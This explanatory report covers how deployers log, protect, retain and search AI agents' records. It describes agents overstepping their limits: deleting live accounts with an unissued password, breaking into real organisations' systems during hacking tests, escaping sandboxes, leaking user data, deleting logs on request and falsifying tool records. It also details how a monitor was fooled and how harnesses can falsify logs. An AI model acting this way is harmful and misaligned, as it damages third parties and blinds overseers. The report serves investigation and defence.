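| The subagent submits the supplier's support form under an invented name | Full, with an alert | Misleads an outsider and is hard to take back |
| Deletes 3,000 "test" accounts from the live database | Full, with an alert | May destroy real customers' data |
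| Stops the logging script because it slows the tests | Full, with an alert | Hides whatever the agent does next |

After the password store denied it access, the agent used the password from the settings file to delete the accounts. Investigators with only a record of the deletion might conclude that the agent had confused test accounts with real ones. The earlier denial suggests that it was also looking for access that nobody had given it.

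Reading a password doesn't trigger an alert. Elastic found that coding agents constantly read the settings files where projects keep their connection details, and staff who received an alert for each read would soon ignore them all. Elastic suggests comparing the number of reads with what is normal for the machine. If it usually has about four a day, then 20 in an hour from folders outside the project are worth checking.

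### Logging everything or logging selectively

The best argument for logging everything is that nobody knows in advance what will matter. The sign-up code in the example might have contained a hidden instruction that led the agent to the password store. The metadata would show that the agent had read the file, and version control would still have the file's text. But if the instruction had been on a web page, the page might have changed before investigators checked it.

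A random sample is no substitute for a full record, because the worst actions are rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which reproduces figures from an Anthropic system card, reports unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of the completions (single model responses) that Anthropic monitored. At that rate, 13 million completions would contain at most 26 such transfers. A deployer that kept a random 1% of its records would have a 77% chance of keeping none of the 26 (0.99^26 ≈ 0.77).

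Storage is a fairly weak objection to keeping full records. At 2 kilobytes each, Elastic's 13 million events from two months would take up 26 gigabytes, which is less than many phones hold. At 100 kilobytes each, to allow for file contents, they would take up 1.3 terabytes.

Secrets are a more serious problem, because if an agent reads a password, a complete record of its activity contains that password. Leaving out file contents, as Elastic's script does, doesn't fully solve this, because the script still records the command line, where people and agents sometimes put passwords. Anthropic's browser agent takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, which capture whatever is on the screen.

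The harness can store fingerprints instead, as in the inventory, but it has to find the secrets first. Filters recognise the standard formats of access tokens quite well, but may miss a password made of ordinary words. Even a transcript without passwords can help an intruder. *Blacklight* (2026), from SpecterOps, a company that sells security testing, warns that agents' stored files can reveal what a user is working on and which connected systems an intruder could try next.

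Full records also expose people's private conversations. Elastic left out prompts and responses so that it could assure its engineers that nobody was reading their conversations, and it met no objection to the basic idea. But this removed most of the evidence about why an agent acted. That seems reasonable for a developer's laptop, but it would be a poor choice for the support agent in the customer-list case, which works alone at night. The support agent's full records would still need protection because they contain customers' messages.

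In *Finding Signal in the Noise*, a student's diary for SANS about running a decoy server, Bodolay (2026) found comprehensive logs essential but warned that logs with the wrong scope, or a careless reading of them, can mislead. Similarly, in the release.sh example, even a perfect log from the hook alone would point investigators away from the deletion.

Besides keeping full records of sensitive actions, deployers can store the complete content of every run for a short time, perhaps a week. If a run includes a sensitive action, the harness keeps all of its content for longer. In the customer-list leak, the export would have triggered this and preserved the ticket that the agent had read 47 seconds earlier.

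This arrangement works only if the harness identifies the sensitive action in time. If the harness that sent the police tip had classified submitting the form as an ordinary click, the full content would have been deleted after a week, more than two months before Anthropic contacted the police. A harness should therefore save the run when its rules don't determine whether an action is sensitive.

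## Collecting, protecting and keeping logs in one place

In the customer-list leak, the records could be spread across the harness, the operating system, the database and the model's supplier. If the records stay where they were created, an investigator needs access to all four places, and some of the records may already have been deleted.

The usual answer is to copy all the logs to a central store. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, co-written with CISA, the NSA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and others, recommends this partly because some intruders change or delete the logs on machines they break into. The guidance covers computer systems in general. NIST's equivalent, Scarfone and Souppaya's *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), is still a draft, and the agency is working through public comments on it,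 according to NIST's *Log Management* page.

### From the agent to the store

The table follows the harness's record of the export into the store.

| Step | What happens | What can fail | How to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The harness writes the record | It crashes, or doesn't log that kind of action | Compare with the database's own log |
| Forwarding | A small program sends the record to the store | The network fails and the queue overflows | Gaps in sequence numbers |
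| Conversion | The store renames "db_user" to its common field, "credential" | An update changes the name and the field comes out empty | Count empty fields |
| Clock alignment | The store converts the time to UTC and adds the time of arrival | The machine's clock is wrong | Look for impossible arrival times |
| Indexing | The store makes the record searchable | It skips or shortens a long record | Search for test events |
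| Access control | The store limits who can read the record | Too many people, or an agent, can read it | Review who has searched the store |

Sequence numbers reveal gaps in the middle of a run. If the store has events 118, 119 and 122, then 120 and 121 are missing. But if the machine lost its connection after event 119, there would be no later number to reveal the gap. The harness can end each run with a record of the total number of events, so investigators can tell that a log without this record may be incomplete.

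Test events check several steps of log collection at once. For example, a scheduled job at each source writes a harmless record with a known code every five minutes, and another program searches the central store for it. If the code doesn't appear within ten minutes, someone investigates. Some test events should be as long as the longest real records, because a short one won't reveal whether the store cuts off 5-megabyte transcripts. Test events also won't reveal an agent that nobody connected, so the company has to compare the sources in the store with its inventory.

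Recording when each log entry reaches the central store helps investigators spot clock errors. If a machine's clock runs 90 seconds fast and its entries take two seconds to reach the store, they will seem to arrive 88 seconds before the events they describe. A slow clock is harder to spot because its entries look as if a slow connection delayed them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends accurate time sources for every system, with a backup, and timestamps in UTC, ideally to the millisecond.

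It also recommends a structured format with consistent fields, and warns that cloud software logs can change without notice. The store should therefore keep each original record beside the converted one. If a converter has been discarding the number of exported rows for a month, the company can then fix the converter and convert that month's records again.

A company can't install its own forwarding program on an outside supplier's servers, so it has to rely on what the supplier offers. Some suppliers send records out, as Anthropic's trace export does to a service that the customer chooses. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the service's own retention and access rules apply from then on. Other suppliers only offer a file to download, perhaps once a day, which is too late for a prompt alert. The file-sharing site in the invented case would probably offer nothing, and the company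 would have to ask for the records.

### Keeping agents out of the store

An agent may delete logs just because someone asks it to. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives an invented example. An employee asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and "please clean up the firewall logs". The employee has no authority over those logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

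The program that forwards the harness's records to the store can run under its own account, separate from the agent's, with a credential that lets it add records but not read, change or delete them. An agent that stole this credential could fill the store with false records but couldn't remove the true ones.

Blocking agents from reading the log store also matters, because logs can contain passwords and they show an agent which of its actions the monitoring detected. The Australian Signals Directorate advises putting the store on a separate or segmented network and letting staff see only the logs they need for their work. In the cloud, the equivalent is a separate account with different administrators, so that an agent with full control of the company's main account can't control the logs.

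### How a hash chain exposes changes

Keeping agents out does not rule out tampering by an administrator or an intruder. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length, and a good one makes it impractical to find two inputs with the same value. In a chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || r(i))

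Here r(i) is the new record, h(i−1) is the previous hash, || means "joined to" and H is the hash function. The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0).

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example replaces H with a toy rule that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a number from the new record, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 100. The last column shows what happens if someone changes the second record from 48,210 rows to 12.

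| Record | Calculation | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads ticket 4471 | 7 × 100 + 4,471 = 5,171 | 171 | 171 |
| 2. Exports 48,210 rows | 7 × 171 + 48,210 = 49,407 | 407 | 209 |
| 3. Uploads 1 file | 7 × 407 + 1 = 2,850 | 850 | 464 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain gets 209 for the second record, while the log has 407. If the intruder also replaces 407 with 209, the mismatch moves to the third record. (The toy rule is far too weak for real use. Changing 48,210 to 210 would leave every hash the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.)

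*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, combines a hash chain with sequence numbers. Its checking program recalculates the chain and reports the first break and whether the cause is a missing sequence number, a wrong link to the previous record or a changed record.

#### Someone who controls the whole chain

An intruder who can rewrite every hash can change 407 to 209 and 850 to 464, and the chain will still pass the check. Deleting the third record is even easier, since the first two still form a valid chain. Only someone who has a copy of the original final value, 850, stored elsewhere can detect either change.

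The company therefore needs to send the latest hash somewhere the log's administrators can't alter it, a step known as anchoring. *aiAuthZ* suggests locked storage or a public transparency log, which anyone can add to but nobody can remove entries from. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also lists timestamping services, which sign a hash together with the time. All these services need only the hash, so the records stay private. *A Black Box* stresses that an append-only log in an organisation's own systems still requires outsiders to trust that organisation.

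Anchoring protects only the entries logged before it. If the company anchors on the hour, someone who controls the chain has until 03:00 to rewrite the record of an export made at 02:14. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk uses and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulation.

#### A false record in a valid chain

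A hash chain also can't show whether the harness's original log entries were accurate. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

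*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines hash chains with outside anchoring to protect the events it receives, but guaranteeing that it receives them all is explicitly not a goal. A hash chain over OpenAI's transcripts would likewise have preserved its agents' falsified tool records, and would not have recovered what the container resets wiped.

### Write-once storage and second records

A hash chain lets a company detect that someone has damaged the log, but not recover the original. Write-once storage prevents the damage by blocking any change to a record, or its deletion, until a set date. Some products let a senior administrator remove this block, so the company should choose a mode without that exception, or at least give the permission to someone who doesn't run agents.

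A log that nobody can alter can conflict with privacy, because a customer may ask the company to delete personal data from it. In *aiAuthZ*, each row contains encrypted content and a fingerprint of it. The chain covers only the fingerprint, so it still passes its check after the system erases the content at the end of the retention period. Someone might still confirm a guess at a short item, such as a phone number, by calculating its fingerprint and comparing it with the stored one, so the method suits long messages better.

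Neither technique helps if the harness never wrote the record. To detect the omission, a company needs a second record from a system that the harness doesn't control. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in each one. They also found a naturally occurring gap in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness refused the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. Calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, though each record looked complete.

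A separate ledger kept outside the harness revealed the gap. It recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Comparing it with the harness's log exposed omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and possible fabrications, which appeared only in the log. In the cleanest test, with the rules fixed before the runs, this comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, the best AI reader, given only the log, had noticed about half of the alterations.

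Recording processes as well as model traffic was important. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before sending the result to the model, so the record of model traffic also showed a pass. The process record still had the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and it revealed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

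These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and in the cleanest test the only route out of the sandbox was through the recording program. A company whose agents have other routes to the network would probably miss more of their activity.

Many companies already have a partial second record of what their agents do. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which an agent's signed log contains three external emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. A gateway record of which program connected could have settled the question. The paper proposes that official guidance ask organisations to name a second system that records each class of consequential action, and to compare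 the two records routinely. In the customer-list leak, the database could fill that role for exports and the network gateway for uploads.

### How long suppliers and deployers keep records

An investigator can use a record only if it still exists when somebody discovers the incident. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that discovery can take up to 18 months and that default retention periods are often too short. Many systems also overwrite their oldest logs when they run out of space, even if the retention period hasn't ended.

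By default, model suppliers keep data for much less than 18 months. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and, for OpenAI, a quotation in Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data* (2026).

| Material | How long the supplier keeps it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs, Anthropic API | Deleted within 30 days |
| The same for Fable and Mythos models, versions 5 to 5.2 | 30 days, as a condition of use |
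| Transcripts from Anthropic's hosted agent service | Until the customer deletes them |
| Claude Code and Cowork sessions on users' machines, where Anthropic's Compliance API captures them | Six years, unless the organisation sets another period |
| Conversations that Anthropic's safety systems flag | Up to two years |
| Abuse-monitoring logs, OpenAI API | Up to 30 days |

"Within 30 days" and "up to 30 days" are maximums, so an investigator can't count on finding anything on day 29. For models outside the Fable and Mythos group, Anthropic writes that it does not retain conversation content by default, unless a feature requires it. If a deployer learned of an incident as late as the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip, it would probably find nothing at the supplier unless the safety systems had flagged the conversation.

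#### Zero-retention contracts

Some customers arrange for the supplier to keep even less. Under Anthropic's older zero-retention contract, the company doesn't store prompts or outputs after returning the response, except for flagged material or where the law requires it. The contract doesn't cover the Fable and Mythos models unless Anthropic expressly agrees. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses objected because they wanted to use these models with sensitive information.

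Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. Willing reports that OpenAI announced a system in August to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and outputs.

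These arrangements are good for privacy, but they remove an independent copy that investigators could compare with the deployer's log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched their own ledger exactly. A deployer can't alter the supplier's copy, so it is valuable when outsiders suspect the deployer of changing its records. A copy in the deployer's own cloud account is weaker evidence. Ezell and colleagues accept that zero retention may rule out a fuller investigation, and suggest that suppliers restrict who can have it. A deployer with such a contract should assume that its own log will be the only full record.

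### What storage costs

Suppose a company's agents make 5,000 runs a day, with 2 megabytes of records for each, and the company keeps everything for 180 days:

5,000 × 2 MB = 10 GB a day

10 GB × 180 = 1,800 GB, or 1.8 TB

At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing this costs $36 a month. Keeping it for 18 months takes about 5.5 terabytes, which costs $110 a month. A second ledger like the one in *Hearsay* would add to the cost. That ledger took up 2.78 times the space of the records it checked, but would have needed only 1.08 times without duplicate files.

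Storage cost depends more on the size of each run than on the number of days its logs are kept. A transcript of 10 million tokens, a plausible length for the OpenAI agents that METR studied, takes up about 40 megabytes. At that size, the 180-day total would be 36 terabytes, which would cost $720 a month to store. Making the records searchable costs more than storing them, because search products often charge by the volume of data they take in. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to consider filtering logs before they pass from the central store to the security team's analysis software, partly to limit this cost.

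#### Different periods for different records

The same guidance distinguishes "hot" storage, which is quick to search, from "cold" storage, which is slower and cheaper. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs longer for agents in riskier settings, such as those that help with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account. A company could combine these ideas as follows.

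| Records | Hot storage | Deleted after |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata for every action | 6 months | 2 years |
| Full records of sensitive actions, and the runs that contain them | 6 months | 2 years |
| Other full content from high-risk agents | 1 month | 6 months |
| Other full content from the remaining agents | 1 week | 1 week |

Keeping logs for two years leaves six months to investigate an incident that takes 18 months to discover. The period in the last row is short to protect privacy, since longer storage would cost very little. Some laws set minimum retention periods, which take priority over a company's own schedule.

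#### Preservation orders

Once a company suspects an incident, it has to stop scheduled deletions. The people who run each system receive a preservation order, often called a legal hold, that lists the records to keep until further notice. The order should specify the agents, accounts, dates and correlation identifiers involved. It should cover the original systems as well as the central store, in case a converter dropped some of the data. It should also cover old inventory entries and the agents' memory and settings.

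The request to the model supplier is the most urgent. In the customer-list leak, the complaint came after a week, so at most 23 days remained before a copy kept for 30 days would expire. The company should include the saved response identifiers in its request and cover a wide range of dates, because it can't recover records once they expire and can later release any it doesn't need.

### The case against one central store

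A central log store gives an intruder one place to steal from. It may hold customers' messages, employees' prompts and a map of the company's systems, all indexed for easy searching. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends centralising logs but describes the software used to analyse them as an attractive target and a possible single point of failure. It advises backups and extra separation from the rest of the network.

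Better security does less to answer the privacy objection. A support manager may have good reason to read customers' tickets, and a personnel manager to read staff files, but in a central store one mistake in setting permissions can give the same person access to both. Combining two logs can also reveal things that neither shows alone, such as which employee asked an agent about an illness on a day they were absent.

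Federated search leaves the records in separate stores, sends the same query to each store and combines the results. Each department or country can keep its own access rules, and an attacker who breaks into one store gets only that store's records. The company also avoids moving large volumes of data that it may never search.

The drawbacks of keeping logs in separate stores tend to appear during an incident. The stores may use different field names, clocks and retention periods. A system that an agent has taken over may still hold the only copy of its own log. If the harness's store is offline, a search for correlation identifier N-88 will return the database's record of the export but nothing about the ticket. The search tool must list the stores that didn't respond, or an investigator may assume that nothing happened where records are missing.

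The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on agents warns that local logging rarely provides full visibility. For most companies, a sensible compromise is to centralise the metadata, identifiers and hashes of every record, and leave bulky or private content in separate write-once stores. Investigators can then follow N-88 across every system without opening a customer's message, and request content only for the runs they need. For sensitive actions, companies should also keep a second copy of the content outside the system where the action took place, because an agent is most likely to have damaged that system.

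## Searching stored logs and testing what caused an incident

A company can store every transcript securely and still not know what its agents have done. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic's models broke into several real organisations' systems during tests, and nobody at Anthropic noticed. Anthropic searched the transcripts only after OpenAI announced on July 21 that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

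### Why incidents sit unread in complete logs

Anthropic's incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt said the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration in an environment from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs led to break-ins.

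Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample would have had a 53% chance of containing none of the six runs (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53).

The runs were also long, at 10 to 34 hours of active work each. In one, the model Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its fictional target before it found a real company with a nearly identical name. Someone who read only the first half of that transcript would have seen an ordinary exercise. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the break-ins.

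People sometimes dismiss a monitor's flags when the problem is real. When Anthropic checked the environments in which it trains its models, reviewers wrongly treated some flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. By the spring, problems were arising faster than staff could filter or fix them. If a log search produces more flags than people can read carefully, they are likely to dismiss real problems too.

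### A search in five stages

People can't read millions of transcripts, and having a capable model read them all is expensive, so investigators narrow the records in stages. Suppose the company in the customer-list leak wants to know whether its agents have sent out customer data at other times.

The company should first define the behaviour it is looking for, for example "an agent sent a customer's details to a site that is not on the approved list, at any time since January 1". If the definition were "suspicious uploads", reviewers would disagree about which uploads count. The company also needs to decide which agents' records to search, and can use its inventory to check that none are missing.

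A filter that takes little compute then goes through every record. It can be a plain text search for uploads, email attachments and forms sent to outside addresses. The filter should keep too much rather than too little, since nobody will look at the records it discards.

Next, a model reads each remaining transcript, decides whether it meets the definition and picks out the passages that support that decision. People review the transcripts it flags and compare them with other systems' records, such as the network log.

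Finally, the company notifies those affected. A useful notice lists the dates, network addresses and accounts involved, so that recipients can search their own logs. Because those logs expire, it is usually better to send an incomplete notice early and correct it later.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by July 24. It notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on July 27.

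The search was fast but incomplete. Anthropic said on September 9 that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly, and that the agent had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. The incident happened in January, three months before the earliest case in the July report. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 180 days, the record of this incident would have been gone before anyone found it.

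Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training runs and subagents' logs. In the first stage, Anthropic kept the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

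That last phrase limits the result to serious break-ins. In October Anthropic reported a range of milder behaviour, including the false police tip.

The second stage has to be precise as well as thorough. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had to read 9,200 false alarms. Even at ten minutes each, which is optimistic for runs this long, that would have taken more than 1,500 hours.

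#### How existing monitors performed

Anthropic also tested whether the monitors it uses elsewhere would have caught the first three incidents. The offline monitor reviews transcripts after the event, auto mode checks actions in Claude Code before they run, and the cyber classifiers block customers' attempts at hacking.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
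| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident, after the model wrote about the harm | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 7% | Would have blocked 55% |
| Cyber classifiers | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |

The cyber classifiers would not help in searching this kind of log, since they respond to hacking of any kind and every run was a hacking exercise. Anthropic does not use them or auto mode in cyber evaluations because they flag too much.

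The offline monitor failed on Mythos 5 because it treated the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning trace and showed the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50% of actions. But removing the trace would have been a mistake for the internal research model, because the monitor flagged nothing in that run's tool calls or results. An investigator should therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and review whatever either pass flags.

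Anthropic says its new blocking monitors, which it built after the July incidents, catch the behaviour reliably.

### How many incidents a search misses

The share of true incidents that a search finds is called its recall. Suppose the logs contain 50 true incidents. The filter keeps 90% of them, and the classifier then flags 80% of those that remain:

50 × 0.9 = 45

45 × 0.8 = 36

If the people who review the flags make no mistakes, the search finds 36 of the 50 incidents, a recall of 72%. The filter discards five of the 14 missed incidents, and the classifier discards the other nine. A better classifier could recover some of those nine, but not the five that the filter discards.

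The company has only a list of 36 incidents, so it can't tell how many the search missed. The list would be the same if the logs contained 36 incidents and the search found them all, or if they contained 360 and it found a tenth.

To estimate what the classifier missed, people have to check some of the transcripts it rejected. Suppose the filter passed on 2,000 transcripts and the classifier rejected 1,800 of them, including the nine incidents. If people read a random 600 of the 1,800, they should find about three incidents. Scaling up gives an estimate of nine:

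3 × 1,800 / 600 = 9

The sample makes an estimate possible, but the estimate is rough. By chance, the sample could have contained one incident or five, which would have given an estimate of 3 or 15.

Sampling works much less well on the transcripts that the first filter discards. Anthropic's filter discarded about 472 million. If people read 30,000 of those at random and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 contained one. That would still allow for up to about 47,000 missed incidents.

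A better test of a filter is to run it on known cases. Anthropic's second search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring but fairly weak evidence. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The four were also similar, since they all came from exercises by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. A company can run a larger test by planting a few hundred altered or invented incidents in the logs and counting how many the search finds. Someone who did not design the filter should write them, because its designer would tend to include the signs it looks for.

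### OpenAI's review of past activity

OpenAI's broader review of its models' past activity is taking much longer. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported on September 25, in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, that the company was still trying to establish the full extent of its agents' activity two months after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in. That day OpenAI announced that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, but declined to say when.

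OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by September 26 and expected to notify more, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The total is not a count of break-ins, because OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public. OpenAI started with cases in which agents may have bypassed security controls or made a service unavailable, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Other cases involve agents posting material on other people's websites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe case the company has found.

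The review covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records. AI systems filter possible cases before people examine the evidence. This filtering uses about 7,000 graphics processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. At the storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month assumed earlier, keeping 50 petabytes would cost $1 million a month, while searching them costs at least $15 million a month. OpenAI has said the review will take months, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

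Outside researchers have found traces of the agents on public websites. Fortune (2026) reports that from May to July, agents edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki nearly 30 times, leaving links for one another. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages, some of them about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents also exchanged information on a German programming wiki. When a moderator began deleting its pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with ZZZ.

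OpenAI could use these finds to estimate its own recall. For example, if outsiders had found 12 sites and OpenAI's search had already turned up nine of them, its recall for such sites would be about 75%. The estimate would cover only activity that leaves public traces, because outsiders would not find an agent that read a private database.

### Replaying a recorded run

A search can find an incident without explaining it. To test an explanation, investigators can replay the run. They give the model the transcript up to a chosen point and let it continue, repeating this many times because the model's outputs vary. Then they change one fact in the transcript, repeat the process and compare the results.

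In the customer-list leak, the company might suspect one sentence in ticket 4471. Suppose the support agent exports the list in six of ten continuations with the sentence and four of ten without it. This could easily be chance. The approximate 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, with n continuations each, is:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Suppose the list went out in 60% of the continuations with the sentence and 40% of those without it. With ten continuations each, the margin of error is 43 percentage points, more than twice the 20-point difference. With 100 each, it falls to 14 points, and the company could conclude that the sentence made the export more likely. The company would still have to look for other causes, because the list also went out in 40% of the continuations without the sentence.

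#### What replay changed in Anthropic's explanation

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models attacked real systems because they believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It noted that the newest of the three, an internal research model, had stopped by itself once it realised its target was real, and cautiously took this as consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

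For the September report, Anthropic replayed the three runs with edited evidence.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | Said it might be real in 88% of continuations, up from 11%, but acted outside its sandbox about as often (around 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded its malicious package by the original route |
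| Internal research model | None | Stopped within ten turns in 5.5% of continuations |
| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Never stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | Acted against it in 67% of continuations, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner stating that access was not permitted | 23%, and almost always only to read |
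| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

If a sincere mistake had been driving Mythos 5, it should have held back more often once it recognised that the system might be real. It did so only when the evidence was impossible to explain away. Anthropic also showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model in the original run had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions.

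The internal research model now appears to have stopped mostly by luck, which removes much of the basis for the hopeful comparison in July. The Opus 4.7 results suggest a different problem, because that model treated the company as real but its own actions as permitted. Only evidence about permission therefore made a difference.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the misconfiguration. It concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. The original explanation was partly right, because the incidents would not have happened without the open internet connection. But it would have led Anthropic to fix the sandbox and leave the models unchanged.

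Anthropic also paused the replays to question the models, which was less reliable. Opus 4.7 answered that it had authorisation 75% of the time, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model always answered that it had none. Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when told that the answer was a private note. An investigator who asked only one version of a question could get the wrong impression.

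#### Results for other models

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to compare its models from a fresh start. One was a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its permitted targets. Another was a set of ordinary software tasks that required the model to probe or break out of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
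|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 behaved far worse than the others in the hacking exercise. Anthropic's own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to attempt a sandbox escape, although the company describes Mythos 5 that way. The newer models did better on escapes, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in about a third of the hacking runs.

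In a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, none of these eight models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. This result supports Anthropic's suspicion that flawed training tasks contribute to such behaviour.

The percentages are less precise than they look. An AI auditor ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. The models took severely harmful actions only when they had written, correctly, that the environment or the people in it were fake. This was also a difficulty in AISI's replay of its own incident.

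### What replay requires and what it cannot establish

To test what caused an incident, investigators need the exact model involved. METR could not re-run OpenAI's research model after OpenAI deactivated it, and a deployer that rents a model can re-run it only while the supplier still offers that version. A newer version is a poor substitute because it may behave differently. In runs resumed from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its attack, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 held back every time.

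Investigators also need the system prompt, the settings and the text in the model's context at that moment, which may differ from the full transcript. In long runs, a harness may replace older text with a summary, a process known as compaction. This happened twice in the Mythos 5 run. When questioned just before the second compaction, the model almost never acknowledged a possible effect on the real world, but just afterwards it did so in about 40% of its answers. An investigator who restarted the run from the full transcript instead of the summary could get quite different behaviour.

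The state of the tools is the hardest part to restore. The real websites have changed since the incident, and nobody should let the model attack them again. In its longer replays, Anthropic had another Claude model simulate the tools' responses. The agent might detect the simulation or take a path that the real systems would have blocked. A company that kept a copy of the database and recorded every tool result could replay the incident more accurately, but only until the agent did something it hadn't done in the original run.

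Where a replay starts also affects the result. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the permitted targets immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A replay that starts in the middle of an attack may therefore mostly measure the model's tendency to continue what it was doing.

Even a careful replay can't establish what caused a particular run. It shows how a change affects the odds of an outcome, and the original run may have been an unlikely one, as with the research model that stopped. A replay also can't show what damage the agent did. Anthropic's July account mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database, and the September report adds that Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account. The evidence for the deletion came from the original transcript, and the affected company's records would be the best way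 to confirm it.

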